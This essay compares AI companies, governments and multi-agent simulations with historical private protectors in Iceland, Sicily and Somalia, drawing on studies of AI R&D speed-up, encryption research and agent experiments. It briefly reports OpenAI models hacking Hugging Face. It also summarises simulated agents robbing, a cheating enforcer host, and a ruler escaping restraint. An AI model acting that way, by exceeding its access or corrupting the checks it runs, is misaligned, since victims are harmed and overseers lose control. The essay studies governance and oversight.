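The protectors in Iceland, Sicily and Somalia used armed men to guard farms, shops and lorries. By 2026 a few companies were selling protection by AI systems, which search clients' software for weaknesses before attackers find them. Governments worried that whoever led in AI might overpower everyone else. Researchers had also begun to test whether AI agents, programs that pursue goals over many steps on someone's behalf, could keep order among themselves.

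### Three comparisons

An AI company that guards clients resembles a chieftain or mafia family selling protection. A state or company that uses AI to gain power over its rivals is more like an Icelandic lord or a Somali warlord. AI agents with no common ruler resemble Nozick's neighbours, who must find a way to enforce rules.

Most published comparisons concern AI agents. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether agents would submit to a sovereign, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes expected people to. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared agents' behaviour with research on how punishment deters people. Analysts and journalists describe how AI companies guard clients and how governments try to stay ahead, but they do not compare either with chieftains or mafiosi. Applying the historical evidence to those companies and governments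 is therefore an inference. It must also allow for a large difference from the historical cases, because AI companies operate under states that still hold an effective monopoly of force.

### Guards with a burglar's skills

Anthropic sells one AI model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for security teams and life scientists that Anthropic has vetted. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, explains that people could use the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology for good or harm. In September 2026, OpenAI also said it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

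Anyone who can find a weakness in order to fix it can also exploit it, a problem Skaperdas raised about the guards at Brinks. Sometimes this happens by accident, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Victims of such an attack can at least sue, so the courts that restrain Brinks also restrain AI companies.

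By the test used earlier, a hospital that pays for Mythos is buying protection, because it would still need a defence against hackers if Anthropic's own models disappeared. But some of the danger comes from the industry that sells the defence. The Inquirer reported in August on a letter whose signatories expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, as companies kept building models that can both attack and defend. Tilly's legitimate protector has little control over the danger he guards against. This is fairly true of a single AI company, since attackers could use a rival's model instead, but much less true of the leading companies as a group.

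### How much a lead is worth

Nobody can measure decisiveness directly for AI, because the leading developers have never fought each other. We can instead ask whether an early lead tends to grow, as it might if AI speeds up AI research.

The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes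 other companies' models.

The table shows how a company's lead over a rival would change over a year if the company started six months ahead and the rival kept to the old pace.

| Leader's pace, relative to the old one | Lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 |
| 1.4 | 11 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 2.9 | 29 |

But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and Anthropic's rivals also use AI in their research. If Anthropic and a rival six months behind it both double their pace, the rival still has the same amount of progress to make up, but can now do it in three months. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

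A lead in research may also give little power over an opponent. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company was alone in knowing about the weaknesses, and defenders could switch to newer encryption standards that rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

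The advantage could still be large while it lasted. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. Whoever did this first could read rivals' secrets until the rivals changed their systems.

Distance is less likely to protect weak competitors than it was in the historical cases. It delayed conquest in Europe and helped keep Sicilian mafia families small, but a model running in Virginia can guard or attack a computer in Palermo. AI companies therefore seem unlikely to become local monopolies unless governments block foreign models.

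The value of a lead is therefore very uncertain, but a lead may matter less than the other conditions. In the earlier example of two agencies, one always ended up with everything, no matter how decisive battles were, because clients followed the winner and nobody new could enter.

### The cost of entry

Entry was easy in Somalia, where a few gunmen could set up a checkpoint, but restricted in Iceland, where the law fixed the number of chieftaincies. In AI, building a frontier system is expensive, but building one slightly less advanced is cheap.

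Very few organisations have the computing capacity to train a leading model. A newcomer can get by with much less by copying existing models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the numbers that determine how it behaves. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. American developers have accused Chinese ones of doing this.

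Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks that fierce competition from open-source models tends to keep the price of AI below its value, which benefits clients. A six-month-old model may be good enough for drafting contracts, but a defender whose model is six months behind the attacker's could be in serious trouble, like Nozick's farmer whose neighbours have joined the strongest agency. The AI market could therefore keep many providers for most work but have very few that offer the best protection.

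The leaders can also make copying harder. Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 had automatic filters that screened for distillation attempts, according to The Decoder. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives rivals no outputs to copy, but loses the sales. Selling only to vetted clients, as Anthropic does with Mythos, keeps some of the sales and still makes copying harder.

Entry is very easy for AI agents because their owners can copy them. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent could keep its skills and money while shedding the reputation and penalties attached to an earlier version. A Somali whose relatives disowned him had to find another group to sponsor him, but a copied agent could start again under a new name. Xeer, or Somali customary law, would therefore be a poor model for agents unless each had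 a permanent, non-transferable identity, as the paper proposes.

### Whether clients can leave

Most businesses can replace one AI supplier with another without moving, so they have at least as much choice as an Icelandic landowner had. Prices have also fallen. According to *Behold Mythos!*, in June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to Fable 5 and $50 per million the model produced. By the end of the year, Mythos 5.2 started at $8 and $40. Competition may explain the difference, but so may cheaper computing.

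Friedman's clients could hire any agency they could afford, whereas a client who wants Mythos needs Anthropic's approval. OpenAI also restricts its strongest security tools, so anyone both companies reject has to rely on weaker ones. Even approved clients have limited control. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that Anthropic alone decided how strict the earlier models' safeguards were, without any real public governance.

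In Sicily, each guarded estate made thieves more likely to rob its unguarded neighbours. Bandiera's model suggests that hackers may similarly turn to firms that cannot get the best defences. But the effect should be weaker with software, because fixing a program that everyone uses also protects people who paid nothing.

Clients' freedom to leave carries over fairly well to companies that sell protection, at least while several good ones exist. It does not carry over to a contest for dominance, because people could not escape a state that ruled them with AI by switching providers. AI agents' freedom to leave a platform depends on whether they can take their records and identities with them, since they would otherwise lose their reputations by moving.

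### Income that does not depend on clients

Protectors with another source of money, such as a foreign sponsor or a church that collected tithes, could worry less about losing clients. AI companies still depend heavily on their customers. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. He points out that more revenue pays for more computing.

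Investors are a second source of money. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public, according to Axios. A company with patient investors can survive losing clients for a while, much as a Somali militia with a foreign patron could. But investors usually want the company to earn money from clients eventually, while patrons with political aims may not need a militia to do so.

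The more important change would come if AI replaced the people a protector needs. A chieftain had to persuade farmers to fight for him, and even King Hákon needed their cooperation. A ruler whose machines did the work, collected the taxes and fought the wars would need far less of it. METR's finding covers only a small part of this replacement, the use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic still needed its employees and its customers' money in 2026. If the replacement went much further, the historical cases would be a poor guide, because every protector in them needed many people to obey him.

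### Customers acting together

Merchant guilds won compensation from rulers through embargoes, and Mogadishu's traders helped remove the warlords by paying the Islamic courts. Large customers of AI companies could try something similar, for example by demanding a say in the safeguards that Forrester describes and threatening to take their business elsewhere together. As long as the companies need revenue to pay for computing, such a threat should give the customers some influence.

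A boycott would be weakest where protection matters most. A merchant who avoided Bruges lost some trade but did not endanger his warehouse at home. A bank that gave up the best available defence would be open to attack throughout the boycott, unless a rival's product was nearly as good. Whether such a rival exists depends partly on the cost of entry. The Palermo shopkeepers who refused to pay the mafia could turn to the police, and the bank would need an equivalent.

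Customers who organise may also use their power against others, as the German Hanse did when it shut out English and Scottish merchants. A club of large firms with privileged access to the strongest models might prefer that its competitors not have that access. There has not yet been a boycott or club of this kind to test either possibility.

### The state above the companies

In December 2026 the relationship between AI companies and the US government became unusually visible. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, about faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it was unclear whether they all did. Two days later the NSA disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett,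 2026).

The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement. According to Anthropic, the two companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The government has sometimes gone beyond requests. VandeHei writes that it has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". According to Anthropic's product page, Mythos 5 became unavailable, and the company restored it for some American organisations after the government lifted export controls. A company that may need permission to sell its product is more like a bank's hired guards than a goði.

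In Iceland, an outside power absorbed the last private protectors, while in Somalia, outside power kept rival ones in business. The American government has so far done neither with its AI companies, though it could take control of them or prevent one from taking over the others. Its weakness is a lack of knowledge. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency able to test the top models properly, and notes that the companies police themselves.

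Relying on a company's own account has risks, even when the company is open about its work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

No such authority stands over the United States and China. American intelligence officials feared that China might steal the cryptographic work, according to VandeHei, and the companies cited foreign research in their statement as a reason to continue. This resembles the rivalry among the lords in Konrad and Skaperdas's paper, where each side arms because the other does. The historical evidence about rival protectors therefore applies better to governments than to the companies under them, although the lords had no nuclear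 weapons to deter an attack.

### Agents in a state of nature

Dai and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether agents would create a ruler. They gave nine agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, two units of food and ten of land each. Each agent ate one unit of food a day and could farm, trade, rob or donate. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior, who could take its goods at will and was expected to protect it from others.

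All four basic runs ended with everyone under one ruler. Over 85 runs, many with altered settings, robbery fell from 39 percent of actions before there was a single ruler to 4 percent afterwards. Farming rose from 48 to 74 percent and trade from 13 to 23 percent, and no agent ever donated anything.

The experiment's rules explain much of this. Strength counted for little, since an agent one standard deviation above average strength beat an agent one below only about 60 percent of the time. An agent that conceded could never leave its superior, and its own subordinates came with it. Each submission removed an independent agent and nothing could create another, so eight submissions were enough to produce a single ruler. Subordinates also could not resist their superiors, which by itself reduces the number of fights. Icelandic farmers could renounce their chieftain every year, and a version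 of the experiment with that rule might have ended differently.

*MASS* (2026) used a simulation to vary decisiveness directly, through m, the exponent in Tullock's formula. Leaders began to emerge when m reached 0.86 and became stable above 0.97. Spending on conflict fell from about 23 percent of resources to under 10 percent. Both figures are well below the 30 to 45 percent predicted, where there is no state, by the theory the paper cites. *MASS* nevertheless describes its results as empirical support for the theory that conflict creates states.

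Other experiments gave agents more freedom. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days with the same roles and rules but different models. Agents could vote on laws and commit crimes, and crimes went unpunished. One town kept a stable government by discussion. In the Grok town, all ten agents died within four days, and another town lost all its agents with little violence. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each town ran only once and Hyland-Wood and colleagues later found large differences between runs with identical rules.

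A ruler can also make matters worse. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah 2026), four agents shared a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled before the next round, up to a limit of $120, so together they could take $60 every round without shrinking it. In some games one agent moved last, either as a "boss" who could take at most $30 or as a "king" who could take everything that remained. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds in five runs of each game.

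| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Unlike Olson's stationary bandit, most of these kings ruined a resource they could have kept taking from. In the runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, much as Olson would expect of a ruler who knows his rule is about to end. These results do not contradict Dai and colleagues', because Borah's kings could only take, while the ruler in the earlier study also had the job of protecting its subjects.

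Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulated town to study enforcement, using only Grok agents because that town had been so violent. Punishment had little effect on the worst offender. In one of their studies, a single agent received 54 of the 57 punishments, and punished agents typically committed their next crime one hour of game time later. Software that blocked criminal actions before they took effect stopped every crime. Protectors in Iceland and Somalia, by contrast, could seldom make an offence impossible and had to deter it instead.

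They then divided the agents among three organisations, one of which, the host, ran the system that checked everyone's actions. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false complaints against innocent agents. The victims did not organise as the merchants of Bruges had. They kept filing useless complaints, and nobody proposed removing the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. When the organisations used a shared record that each checked for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. The researchers had helped to design this record-keeping system, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so it could do worse in a harder test.

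Small details can greatly change such results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and described the same strategic character in prose, bullet points or a table. Changing the format moved one model's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points and another's by only one.

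Another problem with using these agents to learn about people is that language models learn from human writing, including Hobbes, histories of kings and many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that submits to a stronger neighbour may be partly repeating patterns from that writing, including accounts of places like Iceland and Somalia, so its submission adds very little to the evidence from those places. The experiments are more useful as evidence about AI agents themselves, because the models' habits are then what we want to learn about. Even so, they cover only particular models under particular instructions, and companies have already replaced most of those models with more capable ones.

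### One controller or divided power

The case for a single controller is strongest if AI can cause irreparable harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that if a technology lets small groups cause mass destruction, civilisation may need very effective policing and global governance to survive.

If each independent holder of a dangerous system has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, the yearly risk of at least one disaster is 1 percent with one holder, nearly 10 percent with ten, and 63 percent with a hundred. A single controller would have to be almost ten times as dangerous as each of the ten holders to be the worse choice.

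A single controller could also slow down, because it would have no competitors to keep up with. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that stopping their cryptographic research would not stop their adversaries' research, and any competitor can make the same argument. The controller could also save what rivals spend on holding each other off. In Konrad and Skaperdas's valley, that spending used up all the gains from protection.

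The case for dividing power starts from the concern that nobody may be able to restrain a single controller. The cheating host in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiment had the same powers as the honest one. In Mogadishu, the traders who had funded the Islamic courts lost influence over them within months of the courts' victory. A controller with advanced AI might need its subjects' cooperation even less, and nobody could replace it if it made a serious mistake.

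In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) develop this case from constitutional principles. They treat certain advanced AI systems as centres of power alongside people, states and businesses, and want a federal arrangement in which each can check the others. Chaffer and colleagues propose several sources of legal authority for agents, with decentralised courts whose decisions would still apply when an agent moves to another platform. They add that uncertainty about who is liable for harm tends to favour large companies, which can manage legal risk more easily. Dividing power may therefore require clear law as well as many providers.

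These proposals are least convincing on enforcement. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues assume liberal democratic states that can already distribute power, so their work offers little guidance on rivalry between governments. Checks also take time, and a fast attack might be over before anyone agreed on a response.

Having too many protectors was often expensive and sometimes bloody, but no chieftain or warlord could have killed everyone, so the historical cases do not show which of the two conclusions is right. The risk that a single holder could kill everyone is a good reason to limit how many hold the most dangerous abilities, even if competition works well for everything else.

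However, limiting the number of holders does not require letting one of them act alone. If two parties must both approve a dangerous action, and each would wrongly approve it 1 percent of the time, both will wrongly approve it once in 10,000 times, provided their errors are independent. Giving a second party a veto over the same system therefore makes a disaster less likely, unlike adding owners with separate systems. The veto is hard to maintain, because the two might collude, as Cowen expected protectors to, or one might find a way to act without the other. Genoa's clans solved a similar problem for some decades by hiring a podestà, but it is unclear who could play that role between the United States and China.
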